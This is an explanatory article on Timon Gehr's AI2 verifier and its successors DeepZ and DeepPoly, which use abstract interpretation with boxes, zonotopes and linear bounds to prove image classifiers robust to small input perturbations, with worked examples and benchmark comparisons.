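# Timon Gehr and the certification of neural network robustness by abstract interpretation

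## Timon Gehr and the problem of proving a network robust

Timon Gehr is a computer scientist at ETH Zurich who works on programs that prove facts about other programs, neural networks among them. A network that recognises images can be right on nearly every test picture and still fail on a copy that differs from one of them by a faint pattern of noise. Testing can turn up such failures, but it cannot show that none are left. In 2018 Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, presented a program that can show it, for one picture and one stated set of changes at a time, on networks that earlier tools of the kind could not handle. The name is short for Abstract Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence. Abstract interpretation is a theory from the 1970s for reasoning about all the runs of a program at once. (The Allen Institute for AI, which also goes by Ai2, has no part in it.)

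### Career and public record

Gehr earned all three of his degrees at ETH. According to his page at the university's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab, under Martin Vechev, his doctorate ran from November 2015 to February 2022. ETH awarded its medal for outstanding theses to his master's thesis in 2015 and his dissertation in 2022. He stayed in the lab as a postdoctoral researcher, and his page now lists him as an "established researcher" in the computer science department.

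Gehr's papers on certifying neural networks date from 2018 to 2022. The first presented AI2. *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) followed with a faster verifier, DeepZ, and much the same group published DeepPoly a year later. Most of his other work is on programming languages. PSI (2016) and λPSI (2020) compute exact probabilities for the results of programs that make random choices, and Silq (2020) is a high-level language for quantum computers. A 2024 workshop paper covers synthetic data for mathematical reasoning in language models.

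He also helps design D, the programming language in which he and his colleagues wrote AI2. Parker (2025), in *D Language Foundation May 2025 Monthly Meeting Summary*, reports him arguing that the whole point of D's "safe" label is to give guarantees, and that in practice it did not yet do so. The discussion was about memory errors in D code and was unrelated to AI.

A search for interviews, talks and forum posts found no statement by Gehr on AI safety beyond his papers. *AI2* closes by calling the program and its approach "a promising step towards ensuring the safety and robustness of AI systems", and its last sentence expresses the hope that extensions will foster more research in AI safety. "Safety" here has a narrow sense, which comes from program verification. A network has a safety property if its output meets a stated condition for every input in a stated set. Robustness is one such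 property. A 2025 survey by Singh, Laurel and colleagues, *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, adds others, such as monotonicity, which requires that a larger input never produce a smaller output. *AI2* does not discuss the separate questions of catastrophic risk and whether an AI system pursues the aims its designers intended. Its examples of what could go wrong are ordinary engineering failures in self-driving cars, malware detectors and aircraft collision avoidance.

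### Adversarial examples and local robustness

The concern behind the paper dates from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that even highly accurate networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples. To make one, an attacker usually takes an input that the network classifies correctly and changes it slightly so that the network gives it a different label.

Gehr and colleagues illustrate this with two attacks on a network that reads handwritten digits. The pictures are 28 by 28 pixels, and each pixel has a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The fast gradient sign method uses the network itself to compute a pattern of noise that is likely to cause a mistake, then multiplies the pattern by a small number and adds it to the picture. With a multiplier of 0.3, it made an undefended network read a 0 as a 9. The second, cruder attack turns every pixel that is already close to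 white fully white, much as a change in the lighting might.

Neither attack needs such ideal conditions. By then, other researchers had carried out attacks on physical objects and had fooled networks whose inner workings they could not see.

Ruling out such attacks requires a precise definition of their absence, and the usual one is local robustness. A classifier computes a score for each possible label and returns the label with the highest score. For a picture that the network labels 8, the robustness region is a chosen set of changed versions of that picture. The network is locally robust on that region if 8 gets the highest score for every picture in it.

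A robustness guarantee depends on how one defines the region of allowed inputs. A common choice is the L-infinity perturbation, which lets each pixel move up or down independently by at most ε. For most of their experiments, Gehr and colleagues instead used a brightening region, in which pixels with a brightness of at least 1 − δ may take any value from their present one up to 1, and the rest stay fixed. Suppose a picture has three pixels, with brightness 0.6, 0.85 and 0.9, and δ is 0.2. The first pixel is below 0.8, so it cannot change. The second can take any value from 0.85 to 1 and the third any value from 0.9 to 1, in any combination.

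Because the bright pixels can change "in any combination", this requirement is stronger than resistance to the brightening attack, which turns them all white together. The region also includes a picture with a shadow across one half, and a great many others, most of which don't look like anything a camera would produce.

The definition is local because it concerns only inputs close to one given picture. A global property, which would hold for inputs in general, would be more useful but is hard to write down. Singh and colleagues point out in their survey that a single pixel has no clear meaning of its own, so there is no obvious formula over pixels that picks out the images of an 8 and nothing else. A computer can work with a local description, such as a given picture of an 8 with its brightness changed by up to a set amount.

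### Why testing cannot settle the question

A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that region, since the changed picture is a counterexample. If the attack fails, the network may still not be robust there, because a different attack, or the same one with another starting point, might have succeeded.

Checking every possible change to a picture is infeasible, even for a small greyscale digit with nine-tenths of its pixels held fixed. Gehr and colleagues count the possibilities for one picture of an 8 with δ set to 0.085, in which 84 pixels are bright enough to change. If brightness is stored as a 64-bit number, each of those pixels can take about fifty trillion values, which gives more than 10^1154 combinations. A computer that had checked a billion billion pictures a second since the Big Bang would have got through fewer than 10^36.

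Random sampling cannot prove a network robust. If a network classifies a million random brightenings of an image as 8, that is decent evidence that it will do the same for other random brightenings, but an adversary does not choose at random. Singh and colleagues note that the untested inputs may also include ones that occur often once the network is in use. Training on adversarial examples with the correct labels usually makes a network more resistant to attacks, but according to the same survey, in most cases nobody can then prove that it is safe.

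### Sound and complete verifiers

The problem calls for a verifier, a program that takes a network and a region and tries to prove that the property holds for every input in the region. If the proof succeeds, the result is a certificate. The literature names two qualities that matter in a verifier.

A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property. Without soundness, a certificate would only be more evidence to weigh alongside test results. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answered "not proved" to every question would be sound but useless.

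A verifier is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves a property or shows that it is false. An incomplete verifier sometimes fails to prove properties that are true. When it fails to prove that a network is robust in a region, the region may contain an adversarial example, or the proof method may be too weak. A low certification rate is therefore not a reliable measure of how fragile a network is.

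A method can have both qualities for these networks, but it may take very long to run. Most of the networks use the activation function ReLU, which has two states: it passes a positive number through unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If the state of every ReLU were fixed, the whole network would reduce to one linear formula, and mathematicians have long had good methods for those. But a network with 600 ReLUs has 2^600 combinations of states, which is more than 10^180. Many of these can never occur, and a clever program will skip most of the others. Still, Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on every instance of an NP-complete problem.

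The same group wrote Reluplex, the verifier that Gehr and colleagues call the state of the art at the time. Reluplex belongs to a family of tools that turn the network into a logical formula and pass it to a constraint solver. The solver searches for a counterexample, which is an input in the region that gets the wrong label, and the property holds if the solver proves that none exists. The name combines ReLU with simplex, the standard algorithm for systems of linear constraints, which Katz and colleagues extended to handle ReLUs. Their method delays choosing between the two states of each ReLU for as long as it can, so it often has to examine only a small part of the 2^n cases.

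Reluplex is sound and complete, which makes it the stronger tool in theory. But in 2018 it accepted only fully connected networks, in which every neuron takes input from every neuron in the layer before. It could not handle convolutional networks, which slide small filters across a picture and were then the usual choice for image recognition. In tests by Gehr and colleagues, it also slowed down badly on networks with more than about 600 neurons.

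The other methods of the period were even more limited. In 2017, Xiaowei Huang and colleagues built a solver-based framework that verified robustness against a set of image manipulations, provided the set was "minimal" in a sense they defined. Gehr and colleagues thought it unclear how anyone would obtain such a set.

### Abstract interpretation

Gehr and colleagues gave up completeness but kept soundness. They did so using abstract interpretation, a theory that Patrick and Radhia Cousot published in 1977 for analysing ordinary computer programs.

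One can often answer a question about a calculation without doing the calculation. For example, the product of two negative numbers is positive, whatever their values. An analysis that tracks only the signs of a program's variables discards nearly everything about them, but for some programs it can still prove that a certain quantity stays at or above zero on every possible run. For other programs, the signs are not enough, because the sum of a positive and a negative number can be positive or negative and the analysis has to allow for both.

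For neural networks, the information the analysis keeps is a shape. Each picture can be treated as a point in space, with one coordinate for each pixel. The brightened versions of the 8 form a cloud of points, too many to list, but a simple shape drawn around the cloud can be described with a modest set of numbers. The analysis carries this shape through the network one layer at a time. Each layer needs a rule, called an abstract transformer, that takes the shape before the layer and returns a shape for after it. (The term is unrelated to the transformer networks behind today's language models.) The returned shape may be too big, but it must include every point the real network could reach.

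After the last layer, the shape encloses every output that the network can produce for any picture in the region. If 8 has the highest score everywhere in the shape, then it has the highest score for all the pictures, and the proof is complete. If another label scores higher somewhere in the shape, a real picture may produce that output, or the shape may simply be larger than the set of real outputs. The analysis cannot distinguish these cases, so it is incomplete and can fail to prove the property even when it holds.

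The choice of shape affects both how precise the analysis is and how much computation it takes. Boxes take the least computation, but a box records only a lowest and a highest value for each quantity, and not that two quantities may always rise and fall together. General polyhedra, with flat faces at any angle, can capture such relationships closely, but the computation they need grows steeply. Zonotopes, a restricted kind of polyhedron with a centre of symmetry, fall between the two, and AI2 relies on them most.

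Others had come near this idea before. In 2010 Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella applied a method based on abstraction to neural networks, but showed it working only on a network of six neurons. In 2011 Swarat Chaudhuri, later a co-author of *AI2*, and three colleagues combined abstract interpretation with constraint solving to prove some conventional programs robust. Those programs were short but had loops and operations on arrays, which are awkward to analyse. A neural network of the kind in *AI2* has neither, and Gehr and colleagues compare it to a circuit, with simple parts but a potentially enormous size. But it has a very large number of ReLUs, each of which bends the shape a little, and the shapes used for ordinary programs were not designed for that. DeepZ and DeepPoly were later attempts to handle the ReLUs better.

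For the 8 with 84 bright pixels, the first step loses no precision, because a single zonotope contains exactly the set of brightened images. AI2 ran the analysis through a convolutional network once and proved that the network labels every image in the set as an 8.

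## How AI2 carries a set of inputs through a network

An image classifier of 2018 usually contained several kinds of layer, and AI2 must push a shape through each of them. Gehr and colleagues translated all the layers into one notation so that AI2 would not need a separate rule for each kind. The basic step in this notation is the affine map, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and sums the products and a constant. A conditional affine transformation applies one of several affine maps, depending on a simple test of the inputs, such as whether one of them is below zero or at least as large as another. Chains of these transformations can express all three layer types that AI2 accepts.

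### Rewriting the layers

In a fully connected layer, each neuron applies an affine map and then ReLU. If the incoming numbers are 2, 3 and 1, a neuron with weights 1, 0 and 2 and constant −1 computes 3, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A neuron with weights 1, −1 and 0 and no constant computes −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The translation expresses each ReLU as a choice between two affine maps, one that changes nothing and one that sets the neuron's number to zero.

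In a convolutional layer, a 2 by 2 pixel filter fits on a 4 by 4 picture in nine places. In each place, it computes a weighted sum of the four pixels beneath it, which is the same as a weighted sum of all 16 pixels with 12 of the weights set to zero. The layer is therefore a fully connected layer whose weight matrix has many zeros and the same four weights in every row. Ehlers (2017) had made the same observation a year earlier in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*.

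Max pooling shrinks a picture by keeping only the largest number in each block. The translation first reorders the numbers so that each block's members are adjacent. A block of four then needs four cases, one for each position the largest number might have. In the block 0, 1, 2, −4 the third case applies, and its map keeps the 2 and drops the rest. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) point out in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* that max(x, y) equals ReLU(x − y) + y, so max pooling could also be built from ReLUs, but the network would be bigger.

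### Boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra

AI2 can run the same analysis with any of the three shapes. A box sets a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate. A polyhedron is the set of points satisfying a list of linear inequalities, each of which may involve several coordinates.

A zonotope describes each coordinate as a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols, which are variables that can each take any value in an interval, usually [−1, 1]. Two coordinates can share a symbol, which lets the zonotope represent dependence between them.

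A zonotope is a box if no two coordinates share a symbol. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) still uses this domain, and one of its examples starts from the unit square, written as x1 = 0.5 + 0.5ε1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.5ε2. Brightening regions are boxes too. A pixel of brightness 0.9 that may rise to 1 becomes 0.95 + 0.05ε, and the picture of an 8 with 84 bright pixels needs 84 symbols. The zonotope's advantage over a box begins at the first layer, where neurons combine the same pixels and so share symbols.

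Gehr and colleagues illustrate the difference with four inputs, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and the map y1 = 2x1 − x2, y2 = x2. The outputs are (−1, 1), (1, 1), (−1, 3) and (2, 2). Suppose the aim is to prove that y1 is never below −2, which is true because its smallest value is −1.

The smallest box around the inputs lets x1 range over [0, 2] and x2 over [1, 3]. To be safe, the analysis must allow for x1 = 0 together with x2 = 3, which gives y1 = −3. No input has those coordinates, but the box does not exclude them, so the proof fails.

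The zonotope for the same inputs is

x1 = 1 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε2
x2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3

with each symbol in [−1, 1]. Substituting these into the map gives y1 = 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3 and y2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3. Because x1 and x2 share ε1, half of its effect on y1 cancels. The lowest possible y1 is −0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = −2, so the proof succeeds, though only just.

| Shape | Whole-number points inside, before the map | Range of y1 after the map | Proves y1 ≥ −2? |
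|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | −3 to 3 | no |
| Zonotope | 7 | −2 to 2 | yes |
| Polyhedron | 5 | −1 to 2 | yes |

Counting whole-number points is a rough way to compare how much each shape adds to the four real inputs. Zhang and Wiklicky (2026), in *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation*, reuse the example and list all seven points in the zonotope. Three of them, (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 3), are not real inputs. The polyhedron is the tightest shape, but it was far too slow on real networks. With polyhedra, AI2 took several days on even the smallest networks Gehr and colleagues tried.

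### Splitting and joining at a ReLU

An abstract domain must supply AI2 with three operations. One applies an affine map to a shape, the meet cuts a shape down to the part that satisfies a linear condition, and the join finds a single shape that covers two others. All three operations, and the transformers built from them, may add points but must never lose any. Gehr and colleagues note that for zonotopes the affine map is exact but the meet and the join are not, because part of a zonotope, or the union of two, may not be a zonotope. For polyhedra, both the affine map and the meet are exact.

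Suppose a ReLU now acts on y1. AI2 splits the zonotope at y1 = 0 by narrowing the range of a noise symbol, here ε2. The part meant to cover y1 ≥ 0 gets ε2 in [0, 1], and the part meant to cover y1 < 0 gets ε2 in [−1, 0]. Neither part is exact. The first still contains points where y1 is as low as −1, but it includes every point of the original zonotope with y1 ≥ 0, since any such point reached with a negative ε2 can also be reached with ε2 = 0 and other values of ε1 and ε3.

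ReLU leaves the non-negative part unchanged. It sets y1 to zero throughout the negative part, which flattens that part to a line segment from (0, 1) to (0, 3). The join must cover both results. Here the segment already lies inside the non-negative part, so the join is that part, with ε2 in [0, 1]. The ReLU on y2 changes nothing because y2 is always at least 1.

AI2 performs this split and join for one neuron at a time. A layer of 200 neurons needs up to 200 splits, and AI2 joins the pieces back into a single shape after each one. (Liu and colleagues describe a version of AI2 that divides the shape by every combination of ReLU states in the layer before joining, which could produce 2^200 pieces.) Even one neuron at a time, the step takes a lot of computation, and later verifiers from the same lab replaced it with a direct approximation of ReLU.

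The soundness theorem in *AI2* covers every network built from these transformations. Let a be a shape, γ(a) the set of points in it, T the real network applied to every point of a set, and T# the analysis. Then

T(γ(a)) ⊆ γ(T#(a)).

Every output the network can produce from a point in the starting shape lies inside the final shape, because no step loses a point. Affine maps are assumed to lose none. At a conditional step, each point satisfies one of the conditions, so it lies in the meet with that condition, and the matching map sends it to a point inside the join. The theorem is about exact real numbers and does not cover the rounding that computers do.

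Finally, AI2 checks the label. For each rival label, it takes the meet of the final shape with the condition that the rival scores higher. If the result is empty for every rival, the network is robust on the region. An imprecise meet can't make AI2 certify a network that isn't robust, since it can only keep too many points.

In the example, let y1 and y2 be the scores of labels 1 and 2. Subtracting one from the other gives

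y2 − y1 = 2 − ε2 + ε3.

With ε2 in [0, 1] and ε3 in [−1, 1], the smallest possible value is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0. Label 1 therefore never scores higher than label 2, and AI2 certifies label 2. However, the two labels tie on two of the four inputs, (1, 1) and (2, 2). A classifier that broke ties in favour of label 1 would mislabel those inputs, so a careful implementation has to require a strictly higher score for label 2.

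The same final shape also shows that the method is incomplete. A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so y1 ≥ 0 holds for every actual output. But the final zonotope contains points with y1 = −1 because the split was inexact, so AI2 cannot prove this property. Zonotopes are usually more precise than boxes, but here a box would have proved it, because cutting [−3, 3] at zero is exact for a box.

### Several zonotopes at once

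Much of the lost precision comes from the join, so joining less often helps. AI2 can carry a set of up to N zonotopes, which together represent all the points in any of them. After a split, it keeps both parts. When the set grows beyond N, AI2 merges pairs whose bounding boxes have nearby centres until at most N zonotopes remain. A larger N takes more time and usually gives a tighter result.

*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives a small network that can be verified with two zonotopes but not with one. Its inputs are the points of the unit square, and it correctly labels all of them B rather than A, though at the corner (1, 0) B scores only 0.2 to A's 0.1. If the analysis joins the two parts into one zonotope after the ReLU, the final zonotope contains a point where both scores are 1.2, which no input produces, and the proof fails. If the analysis keeps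 the parts separate, neither contains that point.

### Tests on digits and photographs

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on networks for two standard image datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes). For each dataset they trained one convolutional network and seven fully connected ones, ranging from three layers of 20 neurons to nine layers of 200. The CIFAR-10 convolutional network was the largest, with about 53,000 neurons. They picked ten images from each dataset and six brightening bounds δ between 0.001 and 0.085, which makes 60 properties for each network.

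AI2 proved eight of the ten images robust on the MNIST convolutional network at each of the bounds δ = 0.025 and δ = 0.045 when it used zonotopes, and none when it used boxes. These runs each took at most a minute and a half. Runs on the CIFAR-10 network took up to an hour, and zonotopes helped less there, doing no better than boxes at the two largest bounds.

On the fully connected MNIST network with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 11 of the 60 properties with boxes, 43 with one zonotope and 45 with up to 64 zonotopes. Going from one zonotope to 64 took much more computation for a small gain, although the exact gain is unclear. Gehr and colleagues also write that 64 zonotopes proved more properties at each of the four bounds where one zonotope failed to prove them all. That should have added at least four proofs, but the totals differ by only two.

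These are small samples, and the 60 properties are not independent, because each region for a given image contains the regions with smaller bounds. The experiment therefore measures how large a bound AI2 can prove for each of ten images. The smallest bound, δ = 0.001, may not test anything. Both datasets store brightness in 256 levels. If the networks received these as fractions of 255, the brightest value below full white is about 0.996, so the only pixels allowed to change are already at 1 and the region contains only the original image. Such cases could account for ten of the 11 proofs with boxes.

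Gehr and colleagues say that training ended when each network had a test accuracy of at least 0.9, which is easy on MNIST but very unlikely on CIFAR-10 for a network with three layers of 20 neurons. Lin, Memisevic and Konda (2015), in *How far can we go without convolution*, reached about 70% on CIFAR-10 with fully connected networks that had thousands of neurons per layer, and 78% after adding distorted copies of the training pictures. Those results were well above the previous best. Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023), in *Scaling MLPs*, reached 95%, but with far larger networks and extensive pre-training. The 0.9 figure may refer to accuracy on the training pictures, or only to some of the networks. Lower accuracy wouldn't make any proof unsound, but a network can be robustly wrong about a picture, so the CIFAR-10 proofs are less useful if the networks were often wrong.

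### Comparison with Reluplex

Gehr and colleagues also ran Reluplex on the fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of one hour per property. On those with up to 600 neurons, it proved about as much as AI2, apart from some crashes. But on the network with six layers of 200 neurons, AI2 with 64 zonotopes proved 57 properties and Reluplex proved three. On the one with nine layers, AI2 proved 45 and Reluplex proved none. Without the time limit, Reluplex often needed more than 24 hours for a property that AI2 had proved.

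The comparison counts only proofs, which favours AI2. Reluplex found counterexamples for some of the properties on the nine-layer network, whereas AI2 does not look for them and left the 15 properties it failed to prove there undecided. The networks also differed from those Reluplex had been tried on. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues evaluated it on a prototype system for avoiding aircraft collisions, whose inputs are a few sensor readings rather than 784 pixels.

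Anderson and colleagues, including Swarat Chaudhuri from the AI2 team, later ran a larger test with 602 brightening problems on seven networks. They could not get the original AI2, so they wrote their own version from the published description. Their new verifier, Charon, combines abstract interpretation with a search for counterexamples. It solved 85% more problems than their version of AI2 did with one zonotope and 60% more than it did with 64, which implies that AI2 solved about 16% more with 64 zonotopes than with one. On the 585 problems with fully connected networks, Charon found 123 counterexamples and Reluplex found one. At least a fifth of those properties were therefore false, and no sound verifier could have proved them.

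Their results also show a limit to trading time for precision. With 64 zonotopes, their version of AI2 timed out on every problem for the convolutional network, with 1,000 seconds of processor time allowed for each. Gehr and colleagues had reported results for sets of zonotopes only on fully connected networks.

### Was AI2 the first of its kind?

Gehr and colleagues call AI2 "the first sound and scalable analyzer for deep neural networks" and wrongly state that no existing sound analyser could handle convolutional networks. Ehlers had published a verifier called Planet in 2017 and had run it on an MNIST network with a convolutional layer and max pooling. Gehr and colleagues do not cite it. For one image of a 3, Planet proved in under two minutes that changing each non-border pixel by up to 8% could not make the network classify it as a 4. At 12%, it produced no result within four hours.

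But Planet's network had 1,341 nodes, and Ehlers had simplified a standard design called LeNet to get it that small. On the full design, finding a limit for a single neuron took more than half an hour. AI2's convolutional networks follow the LeNet design, and the larger has roughly 40 times as many neurons as Planet's. AI2's claim therefore depends mostly on the word "scalable", and another paper had already made a similar claim about size. *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope* (2017) came out some months before AI2. It presents a method that also encloses all possible outputs in a convex shape, and claims "by far the largest verified networks to date".

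*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) makes the narrower claim that AI2 was the first to use abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. This claim is easier to defend and does not depend on AI2's results on ten pictures.

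## DeepZ, DeepPoly and the verifiers that followed

In the DeepZ paper, Singh, Gehr and colleagues criticised AI2's ReLU step as slow and imprecise. That step was a split and join built from general-purpose operations. DeepZ keeps AI2's zonotopes and exact affine maps but replaces the split and join with a formula designed for ReLU.

### A ReLU rule without a join

Let x be the number that enters a ReLU and y the number that leaves it. DeepZ works out the lowest and highest possible values of x, here l and u, from its centre and noise symbols. If l is above zero, y equals x. If u is zero or less, y is 0. Both cases are exact. If l is below zero and u is above it, DeepZ sets

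y = λx + μ + μ·ε_new, with λ = u/(u − l) and μ = −ul/(2(u − l)).

The new noise symbol ε_new ranges over [−1, 1], so on a graph of y against x the formula describes a strip with slope λ. For a neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, λ is 0.75 and μ is 0.375, so y can lie anywhere between 0.75x and 0.75x + 0.75. The true output of the ReLU always falls inside this strip.

Strips with other slopes can also be sound, but they have to be taller. For the same neuron, a flat strip must be 3 high to contain both 0 and 3, and a strip with slope 1 must be 1 high, while a strip with slope 0.75 needs a height of only 0.75. Singh and colleagues prove that λ = u/(u − l) always gives the smallest area for a rule that changes only y. This does not guarantee that the zonotope for the whole layer has the smallest volume. They considered minimising that volume directly, but found that it took too much computation.

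The formula covers both states of the ReLU at once, so DeepZ needs no splits or joins. It also does not change the other neurons' expressions, so a computer can process a whole layer in parallel. However, it adds one noise symbol for each neuron whose sign is uncertain. Larger perturbations make more signs uncertain, which slows DeepZ down. DeepZ uses similar strips for sigmoid and tanh, two smooth activation functions that AI2 did not support.

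Singh and colleagues compared DeepZ with AI2 and with Fast-Lin, a verifier that Tsui-Wei Weng and colleagues published the same year. They tested the verifiers on a fully connected MNIST classifier with 610 hidden neurons, using L-infinity perturbations of 100 test images with ε between 0.005 and 0.03. DeepZ proved as much as Fast-Lin and ran up to 2.5 times as fast. AI2 was slower than both and proved significantly less.

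The largest network in the paper was a convolutional MNIST classifier with 88,500 hidden neurons. At ε = 0.1, DeepZ verified 97% of the properties, in 133 seconds on average. But the network was trained with DiffAI, which optimizes networks to be easy to verify, so this result is weak evidence of how DeepZ performs on networks trained in the ordinary way.

### An example where the join does better

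DeepZ does not beat AI2 in every case. The toy example from the AI2 paper shows this, although the following calculation appears in neither paper. Before the ReLU, the two scores are

y1 = 0.5ε1 + ε2 − 0.5ε3
y2 = 2 + 0.5ε1 + 0.5ε3

The ReLU changes only y1, for which l is −2 and u is 2, so λ and μ are both 0.5. DeepZ's rule turns y1 into 0.5 + 0.25ε1 + 0.5ε2 − 0.25ε3 + 0.5ε4, where ε4 is the new symbol. The difference between the scores is then

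y2 − y1 = 1.5 + 0.25ε1 − 0.5ε2 + 0.75ε3 − 0.5ε4.

Its lowest value is 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so DeepZ cannot rule out that label 1 scores higher. AI2's join gave a lowest value of 0, which showed that label 1 never scores higher. The join was harmless in this example because one piece already lay inside the other. DeepZ's advantage in precision, which Gehr and his coauthors measured on whole networks, therefore need not hold for a particular property.

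Singh and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that DeepZ's rule is in theory no more precise than the box rule, but does better in practice because it records how y depends on x. For the neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, DeepZ's strip allows y to be as low as −0.75, while the box rule's lower bound is 0.

### DeepPoly

In *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019) replaced the zonotope with a different shape. Their verifier, DeepPoly, stores a lowest value, a highest value, and a lower and an upper linear bound for each neuron. Each linear bound is a weighted sum of earlier neurons plus a constant.

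DeepPoly's upper bound for an uncertain ReLU is the line from 0 at x = l to u at x = u, which is also the top edge of DeepZ's strip. Its lower bound is either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ x, whichever leaves the smaller area. With l = −1 and u = 3, it uses y ≥ x, and the area is 2, compared with 3 for DeepZ. Using both lower bounds would reduce the area to 1.5, but a later neuron that adds ten such neurons would then have 2^10 possible lower bounds, and the number would keep growing through the network.

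The linear bounds allow back-substitution, in which DeepPoly replaces each neuron in a formula with its bound in terms of earlier neurons until only the inputs remain. The paper demonstrates this on a small network whose inputs x1 and x2 each range over [−1, 1]:

| Layer | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Affine | x3 = x1 + x2 | x4 = x1 − x2 |
| ReLU | x5 = max(0, x3) | x6 = max(0, x4) |
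| Affine | x7 = x5 + x6 | x8 = x5 − x6 |
| ReLU | x9 = max(0, x7) | x10 = max(0, x8) |
| Output | x11 = x9 + x10 + 1 | x12 = x10 |

Both x3 and x4 range from −2 to 2, so x5 is at most 0.5x3 + 1 and x6 is at most 0.5x4 + 1. Each of them can reach 2, and adding these two limits gives x7 ≤ 4. Back-substitution gives a better result:

x7 ≤ 0.5x3 + 0.5x4 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

The improvement comes from x2, which raises x3 and lowers x4 by the same amount and so cancels. (The true maximum is 2.)

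At the output, DeepPoly finds that x11 lies in [1, 5.5] and x12 in [0, 2]. These intervals overlap, so on their own they do not show which label wins. DeepPoly therefore treats the difference as one more neuron and substitutes back:

x11 − x12 = (x9 + x10 + 1) − x10 = x9 + 1 ≥ 1.

The uncertain x10 drops out, and since x9 is never negative, the first label always wins by at least 1.

Back-substitution takes more computation than any other part of the analysis. For each neuron, the work grows with the square of the layer width and in proportion to the number of layers. Stopping the substitution a few layers back saves time but loses some precision.

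| Network | ε | DeepZ verified | DeepPoly verified | Faster verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,810 neurons, ordinary training | 0.01 | 46% | 69% | DeepPoly |
| MNIST, sigmoid, 3,010 neurons, adversarial training | 0.03 | 23% | 80% | DeepPoly |
| MNIST, tanh, 3,010 neurons, adversarial training | 0.015 | 1% | 94% | DeepPoly |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 neurons, DiffAI | 0.2 | 79% | 78% | DeepZ |
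| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 neurons, DiffAI | 0.3 | 37% | 43% | DeepZ |
| MNIST, convolutional, 88,500 neurons, DiffAI | 0.1 | 97% | 97% | DeepZ |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 neurons, DiffAI | 0.008 | 33% | 40% | DeepZ |

DeepPoly's gains are largest on fully connected networks. A tighter bound in one layer leaves fewer neurons with an uncertain sign in the next, so the benefit grows from layer to layer. On convolutional networks, DeepPoly gains less and can take several times as long as DeepZ. It averaged 400 seconds on the 88,500-neuron network, three times DeepZ's figure. The DeepPoly paper attributes this to the many missing connections in convolutional layers, which zonotopes exploit better. In the paper's own results, DeepZ proved slightly more than DeepPoly on some of the networks trained with DiffAI, although the text calls DeepPoly "always more precise" than its competitors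 on the benchmarks.

The first row of the table also shows how much training matters. That network has about a fiftieth as many neurons as the largest one and was tested with a perturbation a tenth of the size, yet DeepZ verified less than half of the properties.

### CROWN and the question of influence

CROWN, like DeepPoly, gives each neuron one lower and one upper linear bound. Huan Zhang and colleagues presented it in December 2018, at the same conference as DeepZ, and DeepPoly came out the following month. The two groups arrived at the idea independently. Gehr and his co-authors worked in program analysis, while Zhang and his co-author Weng had both worked on Fast-Lin, which came from machine learning.

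*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed how closely the methods match. Fast-Lin and DeepZ both enclose a ReLU between two parallel lines, which explains why they tied in the DeepZ tests. CROWN and DeepPoly both let the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. The 2025 survey, whose authors include both Gagandeep Singh and Huan Zhang, treats the two as a single abstract domain, "DeepPoly/CROWN". Later verifiers that use such bounds therefore do not necessarily descend from AI2.

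The SRI Lab gathered its verifiers into a toolbox called ERAN, and other researchers adopted the networks that came with it as test cases. Serre, Müller and colleagues at ETH, including Singh and Vechev but not Gehr, moved DeepPoly to graphics processors. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* describes the resulting program, GPUPoly, which first runs a quick analysis with intervals. If that determines the sign of a neuron, the ReLU is exact and GPUPoly can skip the back-substitution there. The paper reports the same precision as DeepPoly and much shorter running times on most networks, except those trained on adversarial examples, where GPUPoly took as long as DeepPoly.

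### The limit on relaxing one neuron at a time

DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN all enclose each ReLU separately, given its lowest and highest inputs. The smallest convex shape that encloses a ReLU between those inputs is a triangle, which uses both of DeepPoly's possible lower bounds at once. For the neuron with l = −1 and u = 3, its area is 1.5. Salman and colleagues proved that an analysis using the triangle for every neuron does at least as well as any method in a broad family that includes these verifiers.

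They then measured how good that best case is. Computing it requires solving two optimisation problems for each neuron, and the experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. One of the networks was an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, trained on adversarial examples. At ε = 0.1, an attack showed that at least 16% of the test images were misclassified or could be made so. A fast existing method proved an upper bound of 71% on that share, and the best possible method in the family lowered the bound to 62%.

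An exact solver given an hour per image lowered the upper limit to 34%. So for at least 27% of the test images, the network was robust but no method in the family could prove it. The gap was much smaller for a network of the same design trained for easy verification, where the true figure was 14.5% and the best method in the family could prove an upper limit of 17.2%.

Salman and colleagues list AI2 among the methods they cover, but the toy example suggests that the limit does not strictly apply to it. Minimizing y2 − y1 means making y1 as large as possible, and only the upper line limits y1. DeepZ, DeepPoly and the triangle share that line, so all three give −0.5. AI2 got 0 because its split and join act on the whole zonotope and so partly account for how y1 and y2 vary together.

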